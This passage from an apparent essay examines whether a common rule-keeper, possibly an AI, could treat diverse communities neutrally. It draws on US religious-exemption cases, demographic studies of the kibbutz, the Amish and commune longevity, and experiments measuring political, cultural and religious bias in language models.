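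The court acknowledged that leaving exemptions to elected legislatures would disadvantage small religions, but accepted this as a consequence of democracy. This approach would spare judges from deciding how important a ceremony is to someone's faith.

The requirement that a law apply generally also helps courts detect disguised purposes. In 1993 the Court struck down laws in Hialeah, Florida, that were supposedly meant to protect public health and prevent cruelty to animals. The laws forbade ritual sacrifice by followers of Santería but permitted most other killing of animals. If a government tolerates the same harm from other people, its law probably has another purpose.

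### Mahmoud and the vaccination of Amish children

*Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) gave *Yoder* a larger role again. A Maryland school board had stopped letting parents withdraw young children from lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. Religious parents sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that they were entitled to an order protecting them while their case continued.

In *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the resulting test. A law that burdens parents as the law in *Yoder* did, by seriously threatening their children's religious development, must pass "strict scrutiny" even if it is neutral and general. The government must then show that the law serves an interest of the highest order and is narrowly designed to do so.

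The compulsory lesson about other communities could well fail this test, since parents in the settlement would say it presses their children to see the faith as optional. A rule-keeper might have a better case if the lesson covered only where other communities were and how to reach them, because the Maryland storybooks, unlike such a lesson, conveyed moral messages that the Maryland parents rejected.

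*Miller* applied *Mahmoud* to the Amish. After a measles outbreak in 2018 and 2019, New York repealed the religious exemption from its school vaccination law but kept the medical one. State officials later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated children. The schools and parents sued and lost.

In December 2025, the Supreme Court set aside that result and told the appeal judges to reconsider it in light of *Mahmoud*. SCOTUSblog's *Miller v. McDonald* records that the Amish had also asked the justices to reconsider *Smith*. The order gave no reasoning beyond the reference to *Mahmoud*. Rothschild's *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR as Doctrinal Signal* (2026) interprets it as a signal because the Court had never set aside a judgment upholding a vaccine mandate that lacked religious exemptions. On June 30, 2026, the appeal judges ruled against the Amish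 again.

The judges first asked whether the repeal had a hostile purpose. The Amish pointed to remarks by several legislators, including some sponsors of the bill. The judges replied that a few members' motives are not those of the whole legislature, and contrasted this with an earlier case in which several members of a seven-person commission had made hostile remarks about religion. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes prejudice easier to hide in a large body than in a small one. A single AI rule-keeper would be more like the commission, though its motives may be impossible to identify.

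The Amish also argued that, as a tiny, isolated group, they posed less risk than all the medically exempt children in the state. The judges instead compared the two kinds of exemption as a whole. They added that nearly all children in Amish schools were unvaccinated, the kind of cluster that had worried the legislature. The comparison depended on whether one counted children across the state or within a school.

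The last argument was that vaccination burdens parents more than storybooks do, because parents can answer a lesson at home but cannot undo an injection. The judges replied that the test under *Mahmoud* is whether the burden is of the same kind, not whether it is heavier, and a vaccination rule does not teach children anything against their faith. They compared the two burdens to a large fine and a short prison sentence, which are different kinds of punishment even if the fine hurts more.

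This makes the test easier to apply, since judges do not have to measure how heavy a burden is. But that weight may decide whether a community survives. The Amish said that the fines and the threat of more would close their schools. If so, the vaccination law could damage their way of life more than a few storybooks would, and the test would still not protect them.

### Exemptions as a partial remedy

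An exemption can be better than other offsets because it removes a burden instead of compensating people for it. It works best when few people need it and others lose little, as in *Yoder*. For example, the rule-keeper could excuse the settlement from a census held on its sabbath and count its people the next day. But it could not excuse the converting community from the ban on force without giving up the ban.

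New York's experience shows how a religious exemption can become more harmful to others when the families who use it are concentrated in certain places. The state had exempted religious objectors from school vaccination rules since 1966. Shortly before the repeal, their share of students in private and religious schools rose from 0.54% to 1.53%, but in six schools in the county at the centre of the outbreak, up to 20% of students had religious exemptions. A legislator said that health officials had traced 44 measles cases to one exempt child.

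Someone also has to decide who qualifies for an exemption. Under US law, a rule stops being general if officials can choose which reasons deserve one. New York's medical exemption avoided this problem because doctors had to follow recognised medical standards. Sincere faith has no equivalent test, so whoever administers a religious exemption would have to accept people's word or judge their beliefs.

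Non-religious communities may not qualify for exemptions. In *Yoder*, the Court said that the Amish would have had no claim if, like Henry David Thoreau, they had rejected modern society for philosophical reasons. By that standard, the religious settlement could seek an exemption from a common rule but the equal-sharing commune could not, however important sharing was to its members. The exemptions would then favour some conceptions of the good over others.

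An exemption for a community can also shift the burden to some of its members. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part in *Yoder*, thought the Court should have asked the children what they wanted, since a child who hoped to become a pianist or an astronaut would need more school. The same objection applies to excusing the settlement's children from the compulsory lesson.

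## Field studies of communities living under a wider society's rules

Judges rarely learn what happened afterwards to the communities on each side of a case. To find out whether a way of life survives under rules its members did not choose, researchers have to count how many members stay, how many leave and how many children they have. Nobody has tried Nozick's framework or Alexander's archipelago, so the closest evidence comes from distinct communities inside ordinary countries. Their members could leave, trade with outsiders and learn how other people lived. Some of these communities grew and others shrank, and much of the difference seems to depend on what each way of life needed to continue.

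### Equal sharing on the kibbutz

The Israeli kibbutz is the closest real counterpart to the equal-sharing commune. In its traditional form, members owned everything in common and drew equal shares regardless of their work. But any member could move to Tel Aviv, where engineers kept their own salaries. In *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off*, the economist Ran Abramitzky explains why economists would expect such an arrangement to fail. Able members would leave for higher pay (brain drain), people with poor prospects elsewhere would try to join, and everyone would have less reason to work hard.

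For *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (2004), Abramitzky linked individuals' records from the 1983 and 1995 Israeli censuses to see who had moved between the kibbutz and the city. People who left a kibbutz were better qualified than those who stayed. *Testing Self-Selection in Migration* adds that less-educated leavers also tended to have abilities that showed only in their wages after they left. People who joined a kibbutz had been earning less than those who did not, especially among the better educated.

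An example with invented figures shows why losing high earners is dangerous for a community that shares income. Ten people pool their earnings and divide them equally. Two earn 200 coins, three earn 100 and five earn 60, so everyone draws 100. If the two highest earners leave, the share falls to 75. The three who earn 100 used to break even, but now they lose 25 by staying. If they leave too, the share falls to 60, which is what each of the remaining five already earns, so pooling no longer redistributes anything.

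Most kibbutzim did not unravel like this, partly because leaving was expensive for members, who had no private property to sell. In Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, Abramitzky says that leavers keep their brains, but "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool". Suppose the house and pool are worth 30 coins a year to each member of the group of ten. The three middle earners would then stay after the top two had left, because they would gain 25 coins by leaving but lose 30. If the house and pool were worth only 20, they would leave.

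*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2007) uses a financial crisis in the late 1980s, which made some kibbutzim much poorer than others, to test whether wealth kept members from leaving. Wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and stayed more equal. From the late 1990s, most kibbutzim gave up full equal sharing and let members' pay depend partly on what they earned. A count of kibbutzim would miss this change because the communities still existed after they gave up full equal sharing.

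The crisis is imperfect evidence because it may have hit hardest where managers were poor or members were already losing faith in the project, and people would have left those kibbutzim anyway. A review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* also advises caution in applying the individual records to other periods, since they cover only 1983 to 1995. The founders had chosen to live as equals, while later members were born into the kibbutz and, according to Stanford Magazine, had less ideological zeal. An egalitarian community could therefore lose more people in each generation even if wages outside never changed.

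### Costly demands in American communes

Nineteenth-century Americans founded many communes, some religious and some secular, and most failed quickly. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected historical records on 83 of them to test a theory about why religions have such demanding rules. Every commune has to stop people from living off the work of others. According to the theory, if members must give up things such as alcohol, fine clothes or contact with outsiders, people who don't intend to contribute will stay away, and those who remain can trust one another more.

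The religious communes outlasted the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more of their members also tended to last longer, but extra demands made no such difference among the secular communes. This suggests that sacrifice does not hold a group together by itself. A believer who gives up meat may see it as devotion and admire others who do the same, while a socialist who gives it up because the commune voted for it may only feel deprived.

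The causation could also run the other way. A commune that survives for fifty years has more time to add rules than one that fails after two, and more visitors to write them down. Very committed people might accept harsh rules and refuse to leave, in which case their commitment would explain both the rules and the commune's survival. Sosis and Bressler also measured how long communes lasted, not whether they grew. The Shakers were devout, shared their property and lasted for generations, but they were celibate and depended on converts and the children they took in. When these became scarce, the Shakers almost disappeared.

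### Births and retention among the Amish

The Amish are the best-studied case of a strict religious community with large families. They live in the United States and Canada, limit their use of technology and baptize people only when they are old enough to choose. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 of them in June 2026, counting children. That is 32% more than in 2017, a pace that would double the population in about 22 years. Growth over the last year was slower, at 2.5%, which would double it in 28 years, although a single year's estimate may be off. The estimates are based on almanacs, settlement directories and letters in Amish newspapers, because no census records who is Amish.

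Converts account for almost none of this growth in the Amish population. Amish America's *Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century* reports that the demographers Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff combined 71 church directories, covering about 90% of the Amish, and found 154 outsiders who had joined in nearly a century. The count excludes people from closely related churches and includes many who later left. Anderson said in an interview with Penn State that Amish women have an average of 6.1 children and that about 85% of people born Amish remain Amish.

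Amish women have an average of 6.1 children, so, ignoring early deaths, only about a third of the children have to stay for the population to hold steady. The average American woman has about 1.66 children, so a community with that birth rate and no newcomers would shrink even if nobody left. The Amish population roughly triples in each generation before about 15% leave, while the settlement in the two-community model doubled before a fifth of its people left.

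Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, checked the birth rate from Amish directories against the Census Bureau's annual survey. The survey does not ask about religion, so they looked for households that spoke Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of most Amish, and narrowed the search with questions about telephones and farms. Both sources gave just over six children per woman. The agreement is reassuring, but the directories leave out many of the strictest groups, and the survey sample misses people who have left the Amish and speak English at home.

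Stricter Amish groups have more children and retain a larger share of them. Troyer (2022), in *The Varying Fertilities of the Amish Groups of Holmes County, Ohio*, counted how many children women aged 45 and over had had in five affiliations (groups of congregations that follow similar rules). Amish America's *Who are the Andy Weaver Amish?* gives retention figures for three of these affiliations, taken from Charles Hurst and David McConnell's book *An Amish Paradox*. Multiplying children per woman by the retention rate gives the average number of each woman's children who stay.

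| Affiliation, from less to more strict | Births per woman | Share of children who stay | Children who stay, per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Order | 5.76 | 60% | 3.5 |
| Old Order | 6.09 | 86% | 5.2 |
| Andy Weaver | 7.79 | 97% | 7.6 |

If a New Order group and an Andy Weaver group started at the same size and kept these rates, the Andy Weaver group would be nearly five times the size of the New Order group after two generations. Women in two still stricter affiliations have even more children, with an average of 8.68 among the Hostetler Amish and 10.42 among the Swartzentruber.

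These figures do not fully match other evidence. In *Amish Population Pyramids*, Colyer, Stein and colleagues (2022) used a 2010 directory to chart the ages of people in the same three affiliations. The Old Order and Andy Weaver charts had the broad base of a fast-growing population, but the New Order chart looked like that of a nearly stationary one. Yet a group in which 3.5 children per woman stay should grow by about 70% in a generation. The women Troyer studied had their children years or decades earlier, so younger New Order women may be having fewer. Stone and colleagues also found modest signs of birth control in the wider Amish samples but none among the most traditional households, where married women have about eleven children.

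Researchers have the least data on the strictest groups. Colyer, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Reviving the Demographic Study of the Amish*, note that most Swartzentruber Amish do not appear in any directory. The Amish have long been hard to survey. In 1954 the researcher Elmer Lewis Smith mailed questionnaires with stamped return envelopes to forty Amish people and received no replies.

### Why strict communities can grow where egalitarian ones thin out

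The kibbutz and the Amish both let people leave, but a departure affects the remaining members differently. When an engineer leaves an equal-sharing commune, everyone else's income falls, which gives the next-highest earner more reason to go. Members of an Amish congregation lose a friend and a worker when a carpenter leaves, but they value their worship as much as before. Equal sharing also attracts people who expect to take out more than they put in, while strict rules deter them.

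The consequences of leaving also differ. Greksa and Korbin (2002) explain in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* that young people who never join the church lose some contact with their families. If they join and then leave, the church excommunicates and shuns them, often cutting them off completely. The Andy Weaver Amish apply shunning especially strictly. Their 97% retention rate may therefore reflect fear of losing one's family as well as contentment, and the figure alone doesn't show how much each contributes. A free ticket out of the kind Alexander proposes would pay for the journey but would not restore contact with family.

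Some of the difference between affiliations may come from how they formed. The Andy Weaver group began in the 1950s, when a congregation in Holmes County split between people who wanted strict shunning and people who wanted milder treatment. If commitment runs in families, the stricter side would have kept more of its children whatever its rules were.

The Hutterites, a religious group related to the Amish, own their goods in common, yet they are a classic example of a community with many children in a society with few. This suggests that equal sharing does not always make a community shrink when its members can leave. Hutterites share property as a religious duty and live in colonies with strict rules of their own. The kibbutz's difficulty may therefore have been equal sharing without enough other reasons to stay.

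Strictness does not always help a community grow. In the nineteenth century, American Quakers had rules comparable to those of the Amish and disowned members who broke them. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* describes how their young people left in large numbers. Some communities relaxed the rules to keep them, and others refused and died out. A study of only the strict communities that still exist would include the Amish but miss the Quaker communities that died out, making strictness look safer than it was.

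### Work and television as forms of outside contact

Among the Amish of Geauga County, Ohio, departures did not rise as contact with outsiders increased. Many strict communities limit such contact because they assume that young people who see another way of life will want it. Greksa and Korbin used a 1993 church directory that recorded what had become of 3,768 adult children from 674 families. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of household heads who farmed fell from 31% to 17%, while more men took jobs in factories and construction, often alongside outsiders.

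The share of people who left the Amish fell steeply. About 31% of those born between 1928 and 1937 were no longer Amish, compared with 17% of those born between 1938 and 1947, 11% of those born between 1948 and 1957, and 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967. *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which excused Amish children from high school in 1972, cannot explain most of the decline, because the rate had already dropped to 11% among people who were past fourteen by then. Greksa and Korbin suggest that the outside world had changed so much that the choice between the two lives became clearer. Young people who worked among outsiders could also judge the disadvantages of leaving for themselves.

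The sample has some weaknesses. The oldest group contains only 181 people, and a few of the youngest may have left after 1993. Parents had reported nothing about 29% of the people counted as non-Amish, some of whom may have joined another Amish settlement. The directory lists only families still in the church, so it misses parents who left and took their children with them. This omission probably makes all the rates of leaving too low, but it does not obviously explain why they fell.

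In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, an earlier study found that the children of non-farmers were 5.7 times as likely to leave as the children of farmers. Amish America's *Why do Amish people leave their communities?* reports early results from a researcher's interviews with people who had left, which found that close friendships with non-Amish co-workers had mattered to many of them. But interviews with leavers can't show how many people had similar friendships and stayed. Farm work is evidently not essential to keeping people in, since the Andy Weaver Amish have the highest retention in Holmes County even though only 6% of them farm, compared with 15% of the New Order.

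Television brings contact with outsiders into the home. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied its arrival in Brazil, where the Globo network reached different areas in different years. Globo's soap operas showed much smaller families than most viewers had. Of the leading female characters aged fifty or under, 72% had no children. Using census data from 1970 to 1991, the economists found that a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about 5% once her area could receive the signal. The effect was strongest among poorer women. Parents in those areas were also more likely to name their babies after soap opera characters, which is some evidence that the programmes themselves influenced people.

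Robert Jensen and Emily Oster's *The Power of TV* (2009) followed households in 180 Indian communities from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the communities in that time. After it arrived, women were less likely to say that it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife or that they wanted their next child to be a son. They also reported more freedom to make their own decisions, and they had fewer children. Attitudes in those villages had not been changing unusually fast before cable came, which makes it less likely that the villages were just modernizing early. But women may have learned from television which answers an educated interviewer would approve of, and two years is a short time to judge a change in family size.

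In both countries, people changed how they lived without moving, so a count of departures would have missed the change. The measured effect on births was also fairly small. If television cut Amish births by the same 5%, women would have 5.8 children instead of 6.1, and with 85% of children staying in the community, the population would still more than double each generation. The effect might be larger on people who have never seen a soap opera, but nobody can measure it among the Amish, who generally refuse to have televisions. Their experience in Geauga County shows that a community can survive contact with outsiders at work while keeping mass media out of the home, but not what would happen if it lost that control.

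### Roads, schools and small languages

In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) compared 6,511 spoken languages, over 90% of the world's total, and classed 37% of them as endangered or no longer spoken. They tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment, from rainfall to school spending. Neighbouring and related languages often share the same fate, so the researchers did not treat each language as an independent case.

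The number of people who had learned a language as children was the strongest predictor of its safety, but no fixed number separated safe languages from endangered ones. Neko and Mato, two Papuan languages, have only hundreds of speakers in one or a few villages but are not endangered. Domari has more than a quarter of a million speakers but is endangered because parents are not reliably passing it on.

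Languages were more endangered in areas with more roads and in countries where people spent more years at school. Income per head did not show the same pattern, so general economic development is not an obvious explanation. Contact between languages did not seem to be the problem. Languages on islands or in rough terrain were no safer, and those that bordered on or overlapped with many others were less endangered on average, perhaps because people in such places often speak several languages and keep their own.

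Bromham and colleagues think roads may matter because they connect remote places to larger towns, where the language of business and government is more useful. Officials and traders arrive by road, and young people leave. Two villages that trade with each other can each have a reason to learn the other's language, but a clerk in the provincial capital has little reason to learn either. Connection to a much more powerful neighbour may therefore endanger a language more than contact with equals does.

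Each family's choice also affects the others. Parents who speak only the national language to their children may improve those children's chances of getting a job, but they leave the neighbours' children with fewer people to speak the old language with, which gives the next family less reason to pass it on. This resembles the commune that loses its highest earners, except that nobody has to leave the village. The language might disappear even if all its speakers' descendants prosper.

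The association with schooling is harder to interpret. Most countries publish only national averages, which can hide large differences between a capital city and a remote valley. But a study of one Indigenous community in northern Australia found that people with more schooling used fewer elements of their traditional language, so the pattern is not only a product of national averages. Worldwide, laws that provide for teaching in minority languages were not associated with less endangerment. Schools vary greatly in how fully they carry out such laws, and some of the laws had another purpose. The US Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for example, mainly used children's first languages to help them move to English.

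The best model explained 34% of the variation in endangerment. It compares languages at roughly one moment, so it cannot show that building a particular road caused a particular loss. Bromham and colleagues also projected that at least 1,500 languages could no longer be spoken by the end of the century unless people intervene. That forecast is based mostly on the ages of existing speakers. If only grandparents speak a language now, researchers can predict when its last speakers will die without knowing why younger people don't speak it.

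### Governments that took sides

None of these communities lived under rules that were reliably neutral in aim. Some governments punished people for speaking minority languages or took children from their parents, and armies massacred whole groups of speakers. Bromham and colleagues could not include these events in their model because no consistent worldwide records exist. Some of the language loss now associated with roads and schools may date from such policies. A country's average years of schooling includes time in schools that beat children for speaking their own language as well as time in schools that merely taught arithmetic in the national language.

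Governments have also favoured some of these communities. Israel's leaders valued the kibbutzim for settling and defending the land, and supported them with land and cheap credit. Part of the wealth that kept members from leaving therefore came from the state, and the crisis of the 1980s came after credit had become much more expensive. Neither the kibbutz's long success nor its later troubles resulted from neutral rules. The Amish have grown with an exemption from Social Security taxes as well as the one from high school.

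Comparisons within one country avoid some of this difficulty. The New Order and Andy Weaver Amish of Holmes County live under the same school laws, use the same roads and can take jobs in the same towns. Government favour towards the Amish in general cannot explain why one group keeps 60% of its children and the other 97%. The families may have differed from the start, and the consequences of leaving certainly differ between the groups. But the gap is good evidence that communities under the same outside rules can lose members at very different rates, even when they are neighbours who share most of their beliefs.

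## Experiments on neutrality in current AI systems

The communities in these field studies lived under human governments, so their history can't show how even-handed an AI would be. No AI yet maintains the rules between communities, but researchers can ask an AI hundreds of versions of the same question and compare the answers, which nobody can do with a legislature. Most of these tests use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text and then from people's ratings of their answers.

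### Ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that an AI can only approximate neutrality. They say that a moderate answer is a political position, that silence helps whichever side is already stronger, and that models pick up the biases of the people who write their training text and rate their answers. They add that nobody could confirm that an answer was neutral in aim or effect, because intentions are hidden and results are uncertain. This last point shows only that neutrality is hard to verify. Fisher and colleagues also concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for anyone who accepts that it rests on values such as tolerance.

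They draw on Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees to propose eight techniques for getting closer to it. Four of these concern the AI's answer. Suppose a member of the religious settlement asks an AI whether to move to the trading city. The AI could refuse to discuss the matter, or avoid the question by describing the ferry timetable. It could set out every reasonable view, which is fair but takes longer and requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. Or it could recommend moving and add a label saying that the advice favours individual choice. The label helps the member judge the advice but may not stop it from swaying them.

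Three more techniques concern how one system behaves across many conversations. Under "uniform neutrality", it gives the same answer whoever asks, so a devout elder and a restless teenager read the same words, though those words may still lean one way. Under "reflective neutrality", it mirrors each user's outlook, which would please both the elder and the teenager but might harden their views. Under "system transparency", its makers publish its leanings, perhaps in a "Political Nutrition Label". The eighth technique relies on having many AIs that lean in different directions, so that people can compare them or choose one that suits them.

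Few of these methods would help a rule-keeper. If it refuses to settle a border dispute, whoever holds the land keeps it. It cannot mirror both sides' views in one ruling. A single rule-keeper also has no competitors with other leanings, although each community could have its own AI to argue its case. The remaining options are uniform treatment, openness about leanings, and a fair statement of each side's view before the ruling.

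Fisher and colleagues also tested how several models answered political questions. They decided beforehand that the models should give plain answers about where to vote, refuse harmful requests and present several viewpoints on contested policies. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of the policy questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where Fisher and colleagues had wanted a plain answer. Companies have long since replaced both models, but the disagreement about rights still matters because anyone grading an AI for balance first has to decide which questions are settled. The religious settlement might not accept a list that treats every article of the UN's declaration as settled.

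Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, recommend keeping several measures of neutrality even when no system can satisfy all of them, because each represents what some group means by "neutrality". This is good advice for an inspector, but a rule-keeper whose measures disagree about a particular ruling still has to choose between them.

### A test of balanced approval

Another way to judge an answer's neutrality is to ask people who disagree with each other. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, call an answer neutral if it achieves "maximum equal approval". They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least as much from the other. Then they choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. If they looked only at the gap, an answer that both sides hated equally would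 pass.

The researchers chose twenty divisive American issues, such as abortion and gun control, and took ten questions about each from Reddit posts, some calm and some angry. Five models answered every question in their usual way. One model, GPT-5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The 7,434 American participants each gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted agreement with "I approve of this AI response" into a score from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores separately for participants on each side of the issue.

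| Answer | Average approval, more conservative side | Average approval, more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

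Grok's usual answers had almost as small a gap as the balanced ones, but both sides liked the balanced ones better. When the researchers applied their test to each issue separately, the balanced answer won on twelve of the twenty, and no other kind of answer won on more than three. The other four models' usual answers pleased liberals more on average, though on some issues, such as school vouchers, most models' usual answers pleased conservatives more. These scores are for models available in spring 2026, and later models may lean differently.

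People's approval of a balanced answer was only about 0.06 lower than their approval of an answer that took their own side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26%. The balanced answers gave each side one paragraph, as on other topics, and Stray and colleagues attribute the fall to people who objected to hearing the other side at all.

Such people would cause trouble for a rule-keeper that used this test. If the converting community disapproves of any answer that mentions other faiths, the rule-keeper can close the gap in approval only by moving towards the converters' view or by pleasing everyone else less. The side that is harder to please gets more of what it wants, so communities whose land depended on the ratings would have a reason to exaggerate their disapproval, which participants in the experiment did not.

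The test also needs a list of sides. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that would guarantee a place to any sufficiently united group that makes up at least one *k*th of the population, where *k* is the number of sides. With four sides, a group would need a quarter of the population. If the commune had only a tenth, it would not be guaranteed a hearing, even though its way of life is as distinct as the others'.

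### What approval measures

Approval does not show why a model gave an answer, so it does not measure neutrality of aim. It is closer to a measure of neutrality of treatment, because readers judge whether an answer presents their side fairly. It can't establish neutrality of effect. Suppose a hundred members of the settlement and a hundred residents of the trading city read an answer about moving between the two, and ninety in each group approve of it. Afterwards, five of the settlement's members move to the city and nobody moves the other way, so the settlement shrinks even though approval was equal.

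Stray and colleagues accept this. They argue that an AI that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to do so, and that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade. They expect readers to rate an answer lower if it manipulates them, but that protects people only from manipulation they notice.

An experiment during the 2024 US election shows that people can find an AI fair while it changes what they intend to do. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide based on nonpartisan data, which researchers tested with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Its users rated it accurate and unbiased. Compared with people who used their preferred sources, they were also more likely to say they would vote, felt less hostile to the other party, and chose candidates closer to their own policy views. These effects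 don't amount to a push towards one party, and a good guide should help people find candidates they agree with. But a rule-keeper's reputation for fairness would not prove that it had left people's choices alone.

### Whether AI help makes people more alike

An AI can also change how people express a way of life without offering an opinion about it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some of the writers, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o for finishing their sentences as they typed. The model's instructions did not mention any country, but the first food it suggested to the Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival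 was always Christmas.

The suggestions made Indian and American essays more alike, raising their average similarity in meaning from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Indians who had the suggestions moved further towards the style of Americans writing without them (0.22 standard deviations) than Americans who had the suggestions moved towards the style of Indians writing without them (0.12), though both shifts were small.

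The writing changed in style as well as subject. From the leave emails alone, a simple statistical model could tell Indian from American writers 83% of the time when they wrote unaided, but only 60% of the time when they had suggestions, where guessing "Indian" every time would have been right 55% of the time. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain this, since errors fell by a similar amount in both countries. Religious detail could disappear too. One Indian who wrote unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another with suggestions wrote about family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

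This is probably the closest experimental parallel to a common rule with a neutral aim and unequal effects. Nobody told the system to promote American habits, and everyone received the same service, but Indians' writing changed more. The sample was small, with 24 Indians writing unaided. Indians who do paid tasks on an international website may also know American culture better than most other Indians do.

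A newer experiment found that the influence can go in either direction. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 175 Japanese and American workers write difficult emails to a boss in their own languages. Each person wrote one email unaided, one with a direct AI draft available and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft available. Their emails became more like whichever draft they saw. Japanese workers changed most with the direct draft and Americans with the apologetic one. Everyone wrote the unaided email first, so tiredness might explain some of the differences between it and the later emails, but not why the two drafts had opposite effects.

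The researchers chose the drafts that differed most, so the experiment shows what effects drafts can have but not their usual effects. They also found that three models wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese. An AI that adapts to each community's customs might therefore put less pressure on those customs, which is a reason not to treat everyone identically.

AI help may affect the opinions people state. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 100 Americans wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an AI however they liked. Essays by heavy users were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without AI. For example, if 30 in 100 essays written without AI were neutral, about 51 in 100 essays by heavy users would be. Heavy users also said their essays sounded less like them,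 though they were just as satisfied with the result.

Light users' essays looked much like those written without the AI. People chose how much to use it, and those with no firm opinion may have relied on it most. A second test in the same paper avoids this problem. It compares students' revisions of 86 essays on self-driving cars from 2021, each with comments from an expert, with three AI models' revisions of the same drafts. The students made small changes that went in many directions, while the models made larger changes that tended to go the same way, often towards support for self-driving cars, even when told to make only minimal edits. But the students had no chance to reject the AI's edits, as a real user could.

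An assistant that makes essays more neutral may look fair, but its effects would be unequal if the trading city is comfortable with "it depends" and the religious settlement thinks some questions have one true answer. A young believer who asks for help with an essay on wealth could end up with a balanced survey instead of a confession of faith. However, the trial recorded what people wrote, and someone can hand in a neutral essay without becoming less devout.

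### Advice about faith and loyalty

Some of the most relevant tests directly examine how models respond to someone leaving one community for another. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models that a user had belonged to one religion for life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. They used 14 religious or non-religious positions, giving 182 possible moves. Another model scored each answer from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement). If a model treated a religion evenly, its answers about joining and leaving that religion would receive the same average score.

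Every model treated some positions unevenly. On average, the answers were more encouraging about joining than leaving the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths, and the reverse for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The pattern differed between Jehovah's Witnesses and atheists, however. The models discouraged joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged leaving, but they were fairly supportive of people who wanted to become atheists and even more supportive of atheists who wanted to become something else. Claude models tended to discourage conversions in general, while most others tended to encourage them.

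An uneven answer can still be fair. When a simulated Jewish user considered joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned that former members report serious psychological harm from leaving. If that is true, a friend might give the same warning. The religious settlement would draw similar warnings, since members who leave may lose their families. An AI that mentioned this risk to everyone thinking of joining would be giving them accurate information, and the settlement would gain fewer members. Leaving it out would help the settlement, to the newcomers' disadvantage.

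The scoring has weaknesses. Its instructions described the task as detecting bias, and six human raters checked only 28 answers, although they mostly agreed with the scores. The simulated users also gave no reasons for wanting to convert, and a real person who mentioned a marriage or a crisis of faith might get different advice.

Models can also disadvantage religious people by leaving religion out. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness and marriage. Only about 8% of answers mentioned religion, even though any reference to a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer or meditation counted. When 1,125 Americans were surveyed on whether an answer to such questions might refer to religion, they typically said "maybe". The paper warns that "secularism is not necessarily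 neutrality".

The 8% figure exaggerates the general pattern, because the researchers kept only the 150 of 343 questions with the largest gap between people's expectations and the models' answers. One of the 150 was "How old is the universe?", and an answer of 13.8 billion years counted as leaving religion out. The survey asked what people would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, who may know each other's faith. Both religion studies come from a consortium of mostly religious universities, which has an interest in the subject but has published its questions and scoring methods.

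AI models may give loyalty to a group less weight than the group's members would. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares what models call right, what they predict people would do and what they would decide themselves. Loyalty is more prominent in the predictions than in the other two kinds of answer. A rule-keeper with this pattern might foresee that the commune's members would protect one another, and still rule as if they shouldn't. That ruling could be morally defensible, but the commune would not consider it neutral.

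### From one conversation to a generation

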